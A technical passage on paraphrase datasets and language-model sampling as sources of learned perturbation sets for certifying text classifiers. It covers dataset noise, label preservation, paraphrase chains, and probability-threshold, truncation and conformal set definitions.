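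The judges who labeled Dolan and Brockett's sentence pairs were lenient. In one accepted pair, both sentences name Charles O. Prince as Mr. Weill's successor, but only one mentions that he was Weill's longtime confidant. Dolan and Brockett write that most accepted pairs show only "mostly bidirectional entailments", with some information in one sentence that the other lacks. More than half of the accepted pairs would therefore count as errors under a test of mutual entailment. A strict test would have left only pairs that are almost identical word for word, such as two sentences that differ in whether the euro reached its highest "price" or "level". Attempts to make the judges' task more precise mostly lowered their agreement.

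A generator trained on MRPC would learn to add and drop details such as dates and descriptions. It might learn even this poorly, because there are only 3,900 pairs and Dolan and Brockett doubt that the corpus is suitable for training. Their selection rules required each pair to share at least three words and to differ by at least eight word insertions or deletions. The learned set would therefore lack single-word substitutions and rewordings that use an entirely new vocabulary.

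The Quora collection is much larger. *Polly Want a Cracker* (Mao and Lee, 2019) counts 149,263 pairs of questions marked as duplicates and 255,027 marked as different. Quora gave no error rate when it released the data. It said it wants a single page for each "logically distinct question", but questions can belong on one page without having the same meaning. *Extracting and filtering paraphrases by bridging natural language inference and paraphrasing* (Klemen and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of "How do I learn SQL?" and "Which is the best book for SQL?" A version of the data on Hugging Face pairs "Does our mind control our emotions?" with "How do smart and successful people control their emotions?" A generator trained on such pairs learns to replace a question with another that the same reader might ask.

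Captions of the same photograph differ more. For *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues asked five people to describe each photograph independently, which gave about 616,000 captions for the 123,000 training and validation images. The writers had to describe the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details, but each decided alone what was important. Most writers mention an elephant if there is one, but they use a word like "bright" inconsistently.

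Researchers later reused the COCO captions as paraphrases. Gupta and colleagues dropped one of each image's five captions at random and made two training pairs from the other four. Their raters gave captions of the same image 3.38 out of 5 for relevance to each other, compared with 4.82 for Quora duplicates. Mao and Lee call using COCO for paraphrasing questionable, but *SMCLM* (2025) still evaluates a paraphraser on both COCO and Quora.

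Captions are a problem as training pairs because x̃ depends on a photograph that the generator never receives. Suppose one writer mentions a bus beside a tall building and another adds that the bus is red. The generator can reliably produce the second caption from the first only if the latent vector supplies the colour. The latent ball then covers variation in the photograph as well as in the wording, so the learned set for a sentence about a bus contains sentences about buses of several colours.

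### Back-translation and swapped words

Machine translation can produce far more pairs. Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *ParaNMT-50M*, started from Czech sentences with existing English translations, many of them film subtitles. They machine-translated the Czech into English and paired the two English versions, which yielded more than 50 million pairs. To estimate the noise, they scored every pair by the similarity of its sentence embeddings, and two experts rated 100 pairs from each of five score ranges. Pairs counted as "same meaning" in the table may differ in unimportant details. The last column gives the average share of three-word sequences that the two sentences have in common.

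| Similarity score | Pairs (millions) | Same meaning | Roughly equivalent | Not equivalent | Shared sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 4.0 | 2% | 6% | 92% | 0% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.8 | 15% | 32% | 53% | 2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.9 | 33% | 45% | 22% | 7% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 14.4 | 56% | 43% | 1% | 17% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 18.0 | 86% | 13% | 1% | 35% |

Weighted by the size of each range, 56% of pairs have the same meaning, 28% are roughly equivalent and 16% are not equivalent. About 26 million pairs are therefore good, somewhat fewer than the 30 million that Wieting and Gimpel estimate. Many of the bad pairs come from subtitles matched with the wrong Czech line. A generator trained on the unfiltered data would learn some free, conversational rewordings, such as "half an hour won't kill you" for "so, what's half an hour?", but also many pairs of unrelated sentences.

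For *ParaBank*, Hu, Rudinger and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to Czech and French, and made the rewordings more varied by forbidding or requiring certain words. When "occur" was forbidden, "How often do earthquakes occur?" became "How often are earthquakes happening?" The collection has 79.5 million English sentences with about four rewordings each.

Hu and colleagues' ratings show that greater variety came with less similarity in meaning. On a scale of 0 to 100 for that similarity, ParaNMT's Czech-English pairs scored 73.4, and Hu and colleagues' own translations with no forbidden words scored 79.6. Forbidding three of the original's more common words lowered the score to 66.7, while word overlap with the original, measured by a variant of BLEU, fell from 34.1 to 14.7. A rewriting model that they trained on ParaBank turned "it's nothing to be ashamed of" into "there's nothing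 you can do about it", so errors in meaning do reach the generator.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) collects pairs that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Some pairs come from swapping words within a sentence, and others from translating a sentence into German and back. Five raters judged each pair, and individual raters agreed with the majority 92 to 95% of the time. The raters rejected 67% of the swapped pairs from Quora and 88% of those from Wikipedia as paraphrases, but only 1,376 of the 26,897 back-translated pairs, or 5%.

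That 5% doesn't show that back-translation is safe in general, because Zhang and colleagues kept only back-translations whose word counts were at least 0.9 similar to the original's. The resulting pairs are near-copies. A typical change is moving "in 1953" to the front of a sentence or replacing "formed" with "founded".

About a third of the 108,463 labelled pairs in PAWS are paraphrases. The CVAE objective cannot use the others, so a generator would have about 36,000 pairs to learn reorderings and small substitutions from. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021), by contrast, looks for paraphrases that share as few words as possible.

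The rejected pairs can help train a model to filter other collections. BERT, a pretrained language model, classified only 33% of PAWS's Quora pairs correctly after training on ordinary Quora data. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised this to 85%. A filter trained on ordinary Quora data alone would probably accept many pairs in which one sentence reverses the roles in the other.

### Pairs written by language models

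In newer collections, the prompt and the checks on the output replace the acceptance rule. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Vietnamese Sentence Paraphrases* (2025), Google's Gemini wrote the rewordings. Three annotators judged each pair, and it stayed in the collection if at least two found the meaning intact and the grammar and spelling correct. *German4All* (2025) provides five versions of each text at different levels of difficulty. People checked 75 of its pairs, and agreement in one group of raters was very low. A language model judged the full corpus. A generator trained on this data would learn to make texts easier or harder to read.

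*ParaFusion* (2024), an English collection written with language models, criticises older sources, including part of PAWS, as noisy. But it is still hard to judge whether a model-written paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Annotators in *Say It Another Way* (2025) disagreed over whether model-written paraphrases were natural and similar to the original, particularly when the model had substituted synonyms.

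### One pair, two tasks

Dolan and Brockett list four news sentences, any two of which would have counted as a paraphrase pair under their rules. In one, US scientists have sequenced the genome of the fungus that causes Sudden Oak Death. In another, scientists have decoded a pathogen that "has killed tens of thousands of California native oaks". A classifier that sorts news by topic should label both as science.

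An inference classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The next table uses each news sentence as the premise, with two invented hypotheses.

| Task | Premise about the genome | Premise about the dead oaks |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Science | Science |
| Inference: "The pathogen has killed thousands of trees." | Open | Entailed |
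| Inference: "US scientists did the work." | Entailed | Open |

If the learned set for the premise about dead oaks contains the premise about the genome, adversarial training teaches the classifier to answer "entailed" for the genome premise, which gives no evidence that trees have died. A certificate over the set would then guarantee this wrong answer.

Paraphrasing can also change a sentiment label. A paraphraser that Wieting and Gimpel trained on ParaNMT-50M rewrote "a decent buy" as "a good buy". Both phrases are positive with binary labels, but they may deserve different ratings on a five-star scale.

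Requiring paraphrases to have exactly the same meaning would solve the problem for inference but not for every task. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) pairs 750 sentences with paraphrases that keep their truth conditions but vary their style. These pairs should be safe for an inference classifier, but a classifier that detects formal language should sometimes label the two sentences in a pair differently.

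No paraphrase collection therefore preserves labels for every task. Corruption datasets largely avoid this problem, because the same pairs of clear and foggy images can train a perturbation set for a classifier that names animals and for one that only tells animals from vehicles. There are exceptions, such as a classifier that identifies the weather. With text, a careful user would have people label both sentences of each pair for the task, and keep only the pairs whose labels match.

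### What filters remove

Nobody can label tens of millions of pairs by hand, so collectors filter them with models. In the ParaNMT ratings, keeping only pairs with a similarity score above 0.6 removes nearly all the unrelated sentences, and 73% of the remaining pairs have the same meaning. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases this to 86% but discards about 8 million good pairs. The pairs lost in that step share 17% of their three-word sequences on average, compared with 35% for those that remain. A strict similarity filter therefore shifts the collection towards near-copies, which a classifier is likely to handle correctly anyway.

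Filtering by entailment targets a different error. Klemen and Robnik-Šikonja took pairs from SNLI and MNLI, where people had written a sentence that follows from a given one. The given sentences come from image captions in SNLI and from ten kinds of written and spoken English in MNLI. The researchers then used a model to test whether the given sentence also follows from the written one. For each setting, they checked 100 of the pairs that passed by hand, counting only those with exactly the same meaning as correct. The results below are for the larger of their two models.

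| Source and rule | Pairs kept | Share kept | Correct by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, entailment most likely | 16,300 | 8.9% | 79% |
| SNLI, entailment probability at least 0.90 | 4,539 | 2.5% | 92% |
| MNLI, entailment most likely | 43,992 | 33.6% | 86% |
| MNLI, entailment probability at least 0.90 | 27,119 | 20.7% | 95% |

Most of the discarded pairs are presumably generalisations, in which the second sentence leaves out something from the first. This error makes the news and caption collections unsafe for inference. The filter is less accurate than its test scores suggest. On labelled SNLI data, 92% of the pairs that the model called entailments were entailments, but only 79% of the pairs the filter kept were paraphrases. One likely reason is that entailment is rare in the reverse direction, so false positives make up a larger share of the pairs that pass.

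Entailment doesn't apply directly to questions, which are neither true nor false. To clean Quora and MRPC, Klemen and Robnik-Šikonja instead ran a paraphrase classifier on each accepted pair in reverse order and rejected the pair if it no longer passed. They report "surprisingly high noise levels" in both collections. This check finds only pairs for which the classifier's result changes when the order is reversed. If the classifier learned from Quora's labels that the two SQL questions match, it may accept them in either order.

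Recent work combines several filters. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) keeps a reworded test question only if all its language-model judges rate it equivalent, and it also filters by entailment. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that people agreed with its automatic filter on 96.9 to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs. Both papers list the same numbers of pairs for the three benchmarks they share, so they may be describing the same human check. If the annotators saw only pairs that the filter had kept, as the description implies, about 2 to 3% of those pairs were wrong. The check doesn't measure how many good rewordings the filter rejected. The annotators judged whether two questions could be swapped without changing the desired answer, which is the right criterion for question answering but not necessarily for other tasks.

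### How many rewordings per sentence?

Most text collections offer fewer changed versions of each input than the image data did.

| Collection | Versions per input |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10 corruptions | 12 |
| Lighting photographs | 25 per scene |
| MRPC, ParaNMT-50M | 1 rewording |
| Quora | 1 rewording for 64% of questions |
| ParaBank | About 4 rewordings |
| COCO | 5 captions per image, 40 for 5,000 test images |
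| PASCAL-50S | 50 captions for each of 1,000 images |
| WikiAnswers | About 25 questions per cluster |

*SPICE* (2016) describes PASCAL-50S, another caption collection. WikiAnswers contains 30 million clusters of questions that users of a website tagged as similar. *Quality Controlled Paraphrase Generation* (2022) calls WikiAnswers, COCO and the second version of ParaBank large but noisy. The second version of ParaBank has about five paraphrases per cluster. *Vector-Quantized Prompt Learning for Paraphrase Generation* (2023) rates WikiAnswers and COCO below Quora in quality.

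On MNIST, one changed copy of each digit was nearly enough to train the generator, because a rotation learned from one digit also works on others. Some rewordings also carry over between sentences, such as moving a date to the front. Others, such as "half an hour won't kill you", fit few sentences, and a collection with one rewording per sentence gives the generator little evidence about which sentences they suit.

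Even five captions leave out many of the ways people describe an image. Chen and colleagues collected one more human caption for each COCO test image and compared it with the existing ones. The new captions had a BLEU score of 21.7 against five captions per image and 47.1 against forty, so the sets of forty contained many word sequences that the sets of five lacked. Some of that variety is in content rather than wording, since caption writers choose different details.

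Among the older collections, those with the most versions per input thus also have the loosest notion of sameness. Language models can now write many versions under stricter instructions. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* builds groups of 50 neighbours around a sentence, including groups meant to keep its meaning. Another language model audits each group, so the quality of those pairs depends on how well that model judges whether sentences mean the same thing.

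## Does it matter that corruption has a direction and paraphrase does not?

Blurring a photograph destroys detail, so it is clear which of a clean and a blurred picture is the original. When two sentences have the same meaning, either could be a rewording of the other, but a learned perturbation set must treat one of them as its centre. For both images and sentences, the choice of centre affects how much information the latent vector must carry, and for sentences it also determines which rewordings a certificate covers. Because a rewording can be reworded again, a series of small changes may end at a sentence that should have a different label.

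### Symmetry and transitivity

In *Mutual Implication as a Measure of Textual Equivalence*, Nighojkar and Licato (2021) use the term "mutual implication" for two sentences that entail each other. They define paraphrases as such pairs in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*.

Mutual implication is symmetric, so "The shop opens at noon" is a paraphrase of "The shop opens at 12 p.m." and vice versa. It is also transitive. Since "The shop opens at 12 p.m." is a paraphrase of "The shop's opening time is 12 p.m.", "The shop opens at noon" is too.

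Blur is neither symmetric nor transitive. Blurring a picture's blurred copy does not restore the original. Applying a Gaussian blur of width 3 twice is the same as applying one of width √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2, so if a threat model allows widths up to 3, two allowed blurs in a row can produce a picture outside the allowed set.

Many pairs that people accept as paraphrases have a direction. In the corpus described in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators found entailment both ways in 64% of the paraphrase pairs, one way only in 28%, and neither way in 8%. *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022) describes a generator that lets users choose the direction, so that it either drops or adds information.

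Strict paraphrases are hard to write even on request. Nighojkar and Licato paid crowd workers up to a dollar to reword a sentence so that it looked very different but the two versions still implied each other. An entailment model classified 64.55% of 5,007 attempts, including drafts that workers tested before submitting, as meeting the mutual implication requirement. In one rejected attempt, the worker shortened "Evacuation went smoothly, although passengers weren't told what was going on, Hunt said" by leaving out the passengers. The percentage is approximate because the model made mistakes, such as accepting "Fracture a leg!" for "Break a leg!"

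### Training without a clean picture

Wong and Kolter tested whether a clean original matters by training their CIFAR10 generator on three kinds of pairs. The first model always received the clean picture as its condition x. The second was trained on random pairs drawn from all versions of the same picture, including the clean one, and the third on random pairs of corrupted versions only. All errors in the table are mean squared errors per pixel value.

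| Training pairs | Radius | KL divergence | Error at the encoder's mean | Error after search | Over-approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean to corrupted | 28 | 69.3 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.17 |
| Clean and corrupted, mixed | 34 | 160.6 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| Corrupted only | 28 | 182.9 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.17 |

Wong and Kolter conclude that all the measures are substantially better when the model is conditioned on the clean picture, and they recommend doing so whenever the clean picture is known. In the table, this holds for the KL divergence and the encoder's error. But the model that never used a clean picture has the same radius and over-approximation error as the model conditioned on clean pictures, and after a search its set comes almost as close to the real corruptions. Its main drawback is longer codes, with a median length of 10.8 compared with 3.9 for the model conditioned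 on clean pictures.

A likely reason is that a corrupted picture is a poorer starting point. To get from a heavily blurred frog to a brightened one, the generator needs the detail that the blur removed, and only the latent vector can supply it. If x̃₁ and x̃₂ are independently corrupted copies of x, and I is the information that one picture carries about another, then

I(x̃₁; x̃₂) ≤ I(x; x̃₂).

The blurred image of the frog can't contain more information about the brightened image than the clean image does. The latent variable z has to encode whatever the conditioning image doesn't determine, which raises the KL divergence.

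The lighting data are more like paraphrases, because none of the 25 photographs of a scene is the original. Wong and Kolter trained on random pairs of these photographs, and the learned set still came close to real lighting changes. Learning a usable set therefore doesn't require a clean original.

These experiments used only images, so applying their results to sentences is an inference. If both sentences in every pair have exactly the same meaning, meaning gives no reason to start from one rather than the other. Training on both orders should then do little harm, and it would double the number of pairs. One-way pairs should behave more like the corruptions. A generator can drop the passengers from the sentence about the evacuation without much help from z, but to put them back it needs z to specify what to add. I expect training on both orders of such pairs to produce longer codes and a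 larger radius, as in the mixed image model.

Wording can create a direction even when the meaning is identical. Let A and B be the two sides of a collection of pairs, and let H be entropy, the average information needed to specify a sentence. Then

H(B | A) − H(A | B) = H(B) − H(A).

ParaNMT-50M pairs human-written English sentences with machine translations. If the translations are more uniform in wording, their entropy H(B) is smaller than the human sentences' entropy H(A), and it takes less information to turn a human sentence into its machine version than to recover the human sentence from the machine version. Training one generator in each direction and comparing their KL divergences at equal reconstruction quality would roughly measure this difference.

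### A set that works in one direction

Training on both orders does not make the learned set symmetric. The objective has one term for producing B from A and another for producing A from B, but it does not require the two latent balls to match.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the latent space has one dimension and the radius is 2. Sentence A is "The train is late", which has many rewordings in the data. Sentence B is "The train is running behind schedule", which has only a few, so the prior network gives it a narrower distribution. Given either sentence, the decoder produces the other when z lies between 1.8 and 2.4.

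| Condition | Prior mean | Prior s.d. | Range of z in the ball | Shortest u that gives the other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | −3 to 3 | 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | −1 to 1 | 1.8 / 0.5 = 3.6 |

S(A) therefore contains B, but S(B) does not contain A. If the held-out data included the pair with B as the condition and A as the target, and the encoder placed its mean in the right range, the maximum rule would raise the radius to at least 3.6. That would bring A into S(B), but it would also enlarge the sets of all other sentences. Pairs outside the held-out data could still be one-way.

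A learned set S(x) may not contain x itself. Wong and Kolter think the mixed model needed a radius of 34 because it had to produce the original pictures as well as the corrupted ones. A paraphraser trained only on pairs of different sentences is unlikely to return its input unchanged, so anyone who certifies a classifier over S(x) should also check the classifier's answer on x.

In the example, a certificate at A guarantees that the classifier gives B the same answer as the other members of S(A). It does not cover further rewordings of B, which need their own certificate over S(B). This matters in practice because people may type B without having seen A. There is a reason to centre a foggy photograph's set on the clear scene, since the fog was added to that scene, but a test sentence is the centre only because that wording happened to be in the data set.

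### Chains of paraphrases

If paraphrase were exactly transitive, the true perturbation set of a sentence would be every sentence with the same meaning. These sentences would all share the same set, and it would have no centre. A larger latent radius would then only add more paraphrases, whereas a larger radius for blur can add more heavily blurred images.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, applied this idea to the Quora questions. They linked all pairs marked as duplicates and treated any two questions joined by a chain of links as paraphrases, which produced more than 114,000 new paraphrase pairs. They also found 90 pairs that Quora had labeled different even though a chain of duplicates joined them. They assumed these labels were mistakes and reversed them.

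Some of them were clearly mistakes, such as two ways of asking how to find out who has unfollowed you on Instagram. In other cases the chain was wrong. It joined "When do people usually get married?" to "Why do people get married?" It also joined a question comparing the Sahara's temperatures with "other deserts" to one version about the Thar Desert and another about the Gibson Desert, so the Thar and Gibson questions ended up in the same class.

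We can't infer from the 90 conflicts how many of the new pairs are wrong, because a conflict only shows up where Quora happened to have labeled the two questions as different. Training a BERT classifier on the enlarged data raised its score from 90.35% to 90.61% on the original test set. On a test set enlarged by the same chains, the score rose from 89.72% to 93.89%, but the labels added to that set were inferred by assuming that paraphrase is transitive.

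Chains also limit what certificates can achieve. If a classifier's answer is constant over S(x) and over S(x̃), and the two sets share a sentence, the answer must be the same across both. By the same argument, if the answer is constant over each set in a chain of overlapping sets, it must be the same at both ends. So if the correct labels at the two ends differ, either some set in the chain has no certificate or the classifier is wrong at one end.

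The same argument applies to norm balls around images, but a chain of small pixel changes from a frog to a truck passes through images that show neither, where nobody needs a certificate. In the Quora chains, every link is a question that somebody might ask. So if the learned sets contain these links, a classifier that must distinguish the Thar question from the Gibson question cannot be both correct and certified at every question between them.

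### Rewording a rewording

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such chains on 1,000 English sentences. Eight language models each paraphrased every sentence 15 times in a row, always starting from the previous output. In each round, the model generated ten candidates and the most probable was kept.

They expected the wording to keep changing, but it usually settled into a cycle of two forms, with each version resembling the one from two rounds earlier. To measure this, they calculated

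τ = 1 − the average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),

where Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the edit distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perfect two-step cycle has τ = 1. The value was 0.60 for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. A paraphraser that hardly changed its input would also score highly, but here versions an odd number of rounds apart differed visibly more than versions an even number apart. The cycles persisted when Wang and colleagues alternated between four models or made the sampling more random. A prompt that demanded more varied wording weakened them, lowering τ on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67.

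Once it is in a cycle, the paraphraser is nearly symmetric, because rewording a text twice almost restores it. The first step, from the human sentence to its paraphrase, is harder to reverse. Wang and colleagues measured how predictable each text was from the version that followed it, and found that predictability was low for the original and much higher in later rounds. The human sentence is thus an unlikely rewording of its own paraphrase. This fits the entropy argument above, although it doesn't show that uniform wording is the cause. Repeated paraphrasing is also a poor way to explore a meaning class, since the chain soon returns to the same few sentences.

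A cycle doesn't ensure that the meaning survives. One paragraph concluded that Australia was "the best country in the world". By the third round this had become "one of the finest places in the world", and later versions did not restore the claim. A classifier that identifies the country an author ranks first should return Australia for the original conclusion but not for the later one. Average similarity to the original fell mostly in the first round and only slightly after that, but Wang and colleagues measured it with sentence embeddings, which can miss a change this small.

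The risk of changing the label can add up over a chain of paraphrases before the chain begins to cycle. If each rewording independently had a 2% chance of changing the label, and a changed label never changed back, the original label would remain after 15 rounds with probability 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74. Anyone who builds training pairs from a chain should therefore compare each version with the first sentence, not only with the version before it.

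Independence is doubtful because the changes tend to go in particular directions. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), six models rephrased 20 texts for 50 rounds, with instructions not to change the meaning. Toxicity scores quickly fell to almost zero, while the distribution of positive and negative sentiment stayed much the same, though individual texts may have changed sentiment in ways that cancelled out. A toxicity classifier that gave the same answer throughout such a chain would probably be wrong about either the first text or the last.

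Repeated paraphrasing can also change how certain a text's claims are. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a language model compared texts with their sources after one and after five successive rewrites, and judged that the claims had become more certain. Clinical texts that had become more certain than the source tended to stay that way, while those that had become less certain were more likely to switch. The Australian paragraph became more cautious instead, so the direction can depend on the text and the model.

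How much this matters depends on the label. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) describes five rounds of rephrasing, with a new predictor trained on the notes from each round. Predictions of whether a patient would return to hospital stayed about as accurate. Diagnosis coding became less accurate with each round, sometimes by a large margin, because the rephrased notes had lost fine clinical details. Since each predictor was trained on rephrased notes, the decline suggests that the text had lost information that robust training cannot restore.

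## What set does a large language model define when it paraphrases?

A large language model that rewords sentences on request defines a probability distribution p(y | x) over outputs y, where x is the sentence together with the instruction to reword it. It has no latent ball, so getting a perturbation set from it requires a rule for which outputs to include. The model writes y as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with a final token that marks the end of the output. As with the text decoders that have a latent vector, p(y | x) is the product of the token probabilities. One rule keeps every output whose probability reaches a threshold, and another keeps every output that sampling can produce. For the same model and sentence, one set may have a hundred members and the other several billion. Neither rule checks whether an output keeps the sentence's meaning.

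### A threshold on probability

The threshold set is

S(x) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ τ}.

The probabilities of different outputs add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/τ outputs can reach τ. With τ = 0.01, the set has at most 100 members. If the model's probabilities are available, one can test membership exactly by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the candidate sentence's tokens and comparing the product with τ. A latent ball has no such test, since a failed search for a z that produces the sentence doesn't prove that none exists.

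A computer can also list the members. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) does this for ARC puzzles, in which a model must infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. The search extends each output token by token and abandons it once its probability drops below the threshold τ. It misses no members, because further tokens cannot raise the probability. At most 1/τ beginnings of any given length can have a probability of at least τ, so with τ = 0.01 and outputs of up to 20 tokens, the search keeps at most 2,000 beginnings.

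Computing time rises quickly as the threshold falls. On 400 puzzles, a threshold of 9% took 9.5 hours and gave an average of 9.3 candidates per puzzle, which included the correct answer for 76.0% of the puzzles. A threshold of 0.5% took 81 hours and gave an average of 84.7 candidates, which included the correct answer for 83.5%. These counts pool the candidates from 16 transformed versions of each puzzle, so a single threshold set would usually be smaller.

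When the list is short, one can certify a classifier by running it on every member. But the set may be empty. If a sentence has 1,024 equally probable rewordings, each has a probability of about 0.001, so none reaches τ = 0.01. This is less likely with an ARC puzzle, which usually has one correct answer on which a good model can concentrate its probability. Any classifier is robust over an empty set, so here too a robustness figure should come with the number of members.

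If the threshold were relative to the probability of the most probable output, the set would never be empty, but we would have to find that output to compute the threshold. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that this can be hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute. The pruned search does not solve this problem, because if the most probable output has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the limit on the number of beginnings is too large to help.

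### Long sentences and short ones

A fixed threshold on joint probability excludes long rewordings more readily than short ones. Suppose a rewording's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 per token. Ten such tokens have a joint probability of e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, and twenty have e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. A threshold of 0.001 would include the shorter rewording and exclude the longer one, even though their tokens have the same average log-probability.

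The usual remedy is to divide by length and require

(1/n) · log p(y | x) ≥ −0.5.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) scores outputs with a length-normalised likelihood of this kind. Normalisation removes the penalty on length but weakens the bound on the size of the set. An output of n tokens needs a probability of at least e^(−n/2), so up to e^(n/2) outputs of that length can qualify. The limit is 148 for ten tokens, about 22,000 for twenty and about 485 million for forty. Without a cap on length, the set can be infinite, because the minimum probabilities for one output of every length from two tokens up add up to 0.93, which is less than the total of 1.

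The search also requires more computation. A ten-token beginning with a total log-probability of −6 fails the test at −0.6 per token. Adding five predictable tokens with a total log-probability of −0.5 raises the average to −0.43, which passes, so the search can't discard the beginning at ten tokens. If outputs may have up to twenty tokens, it must keep every beginning with a log-probability of at least −10.

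An output can also have a high average log-probability despite containing one very improbable word. Suppose the model gives "not" a probability of 1%, and the other nineteen tokens have an average log-probability of −0.25. The output averages −0.47 and passes the test, although inserting "not" may have reversed the meaning. Without normalisation, that word multiplies the output's probability by 0.01.

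### Everything that sampling can produce

The other rule defines the set as the support of the sampling procedure. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes that plain sampling gives even unrealistic continuations some probability. The support is therefore every possible string, which makes it useless as a threat model.

In practice, software often truncates the distribution before it samples each token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. They designed it to remove an "unreliable tail" of improbable tokens that spoils long texts. With truncation, the support shrinks to

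{y : each token yᵢ survives truncation after x and y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁}.

This set is still enormous. If three tokens remain at each of 20 positions, it contains 3²⁰ strings, or about 3.5 billion. If one of the three tokens at one position changes the label, a third of the strings contain it. Running the classifier on all of the strings is impractical, and a few thousand samples cover a negligible fraction of them.

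The support is also too small in places, since excluding one token removes every rewording that uses it at that point. Suppose that a paraphraser is rewording "The train is late" and, after "The train is", assigns a probability of 0.70 to "delayed", 0.22 to "running" and 0.05 to "behind". Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps "delayed" and "running", which total 0.92, and drops "behind", so the support lacks "The train is behind schedule". If the model begins with "The train is" 90% of the time and finishes with "schedule" 98% of the time after "behind", that sentence has a probability of about 0.044, and a threshold set with τ = 0.01 would include it. Yet the support may contain a string of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, or 10⁻²⁰ in total.

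Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) report in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that when a document starts with "Donald", the language model GPT-2 large assigns a probability of 0.96 to "Trump". Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 therefore excludes every other next word.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often truncation excludes the token that a human writer chose, using five open models on fiction, encyclopedia articles and news. The last column below is calculated from the paper's averages, assuming that exclusions at different positions are independent.

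| Truncation | Human tokens excluded | Chance that all of 20 tokens survive |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 18.1% | 2% |
| k = 50 | 8.1% | 18% |
| p = 0.9 | 8.0% | 19% |
| p = 0.95 | 3.9% | 45% |

The last column is only indicative, and Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions can depend on one another. They studied text that continues a passage. A paraphraser is given the original sentence, so it should predict a rewording better than a model predicts a continuation. But truncation more often excludes the kinds of words that a rewording is most likely to change. In a separate test with three GPT-2 models at k = 10, it excluded 42.4% of tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12.0% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

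A fixed minimum probability for each token does better. In a related comparison by Garcés Arias and colleagues, a minimum of 0.0003 excluded 4.2% of human-written tokens and kept 91 tokens on average, whereas top-p sampling with p = 0.9 excluded 8.8% and kept 86.

### Can truncation recover the true support?

Hewitt and colleagues treat a model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of human text and a nearly uniform one that gives every token a little probability. Truncation is an attempt to recover the true support, the tokens that people might write next. They point out that no rule that removes tokens is guaranteed to keep the whole true support, because a legitimate token's true probability may be arbitrarily close to zero.

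A guarantee in the other direction is possible. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a high enough threshold keeps only tokens from the true support. Suppose the model never gives a token less than e⁻ᵇ times its true probability. If some token is truly impossible, the true probabilities of all the others add up to 1, so the model gives those others at least e⁻ᵇ in total. That leaves at most

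1 − e⁻ᵇ

for the impossible token, and any token above this level must be possible. The price is high. Even if the model underestimates no token by more than about 10% (b = 0.1), the threshold is 0.095, which would exclude "behind" in the train example. A threshold also can't remove a bad token that the model ranks above a good one. Finlayson and colleagues get around this in some cases by using the structure of the model's output layer to identify improbable tokens that must be possible.

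Even the true support may be the wrong target for a perturbation set. A paraphraser trained on Quora's duplicate questions approximates the distribution of questions that Quora accepted as duplicates. Some of those questions differ in meaning from the originals, and perfect truncation would still keep them.

### Setting the threshold from held-out rewordings

For images, Wong and Kolter chose the smallest latent ball that contained the code of every held-out pair. The counterpart for text is to compute p(yᵢ | xᵢ) for each held-out rewording yᵢ and set τ to the smallest value. A single mistaken pair does far more harm here than with the latent ball. If the rewordings have probabilities of 0.02, 0.004 and 0.0005, the set has at most 2,000 members. Adding a pair of unrelated sentences with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ raises that limit to 10³⁰.

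Split conformal prediction replaces the minimum with a quantile. For a chosen miss rate α, it sorts the n held-out probabilities from low to high and sets τ to the one in position α(n + 1), rounded down. With 999 pairs and a miss rate of 10%, τ is the 100th lowest. If the new pair is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 pairs is equally likely, then the new rewording falls below τ with probability at most 10%, because it would have to be among the 100 lowest. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model, but a poor model will need a low τ and a large set.

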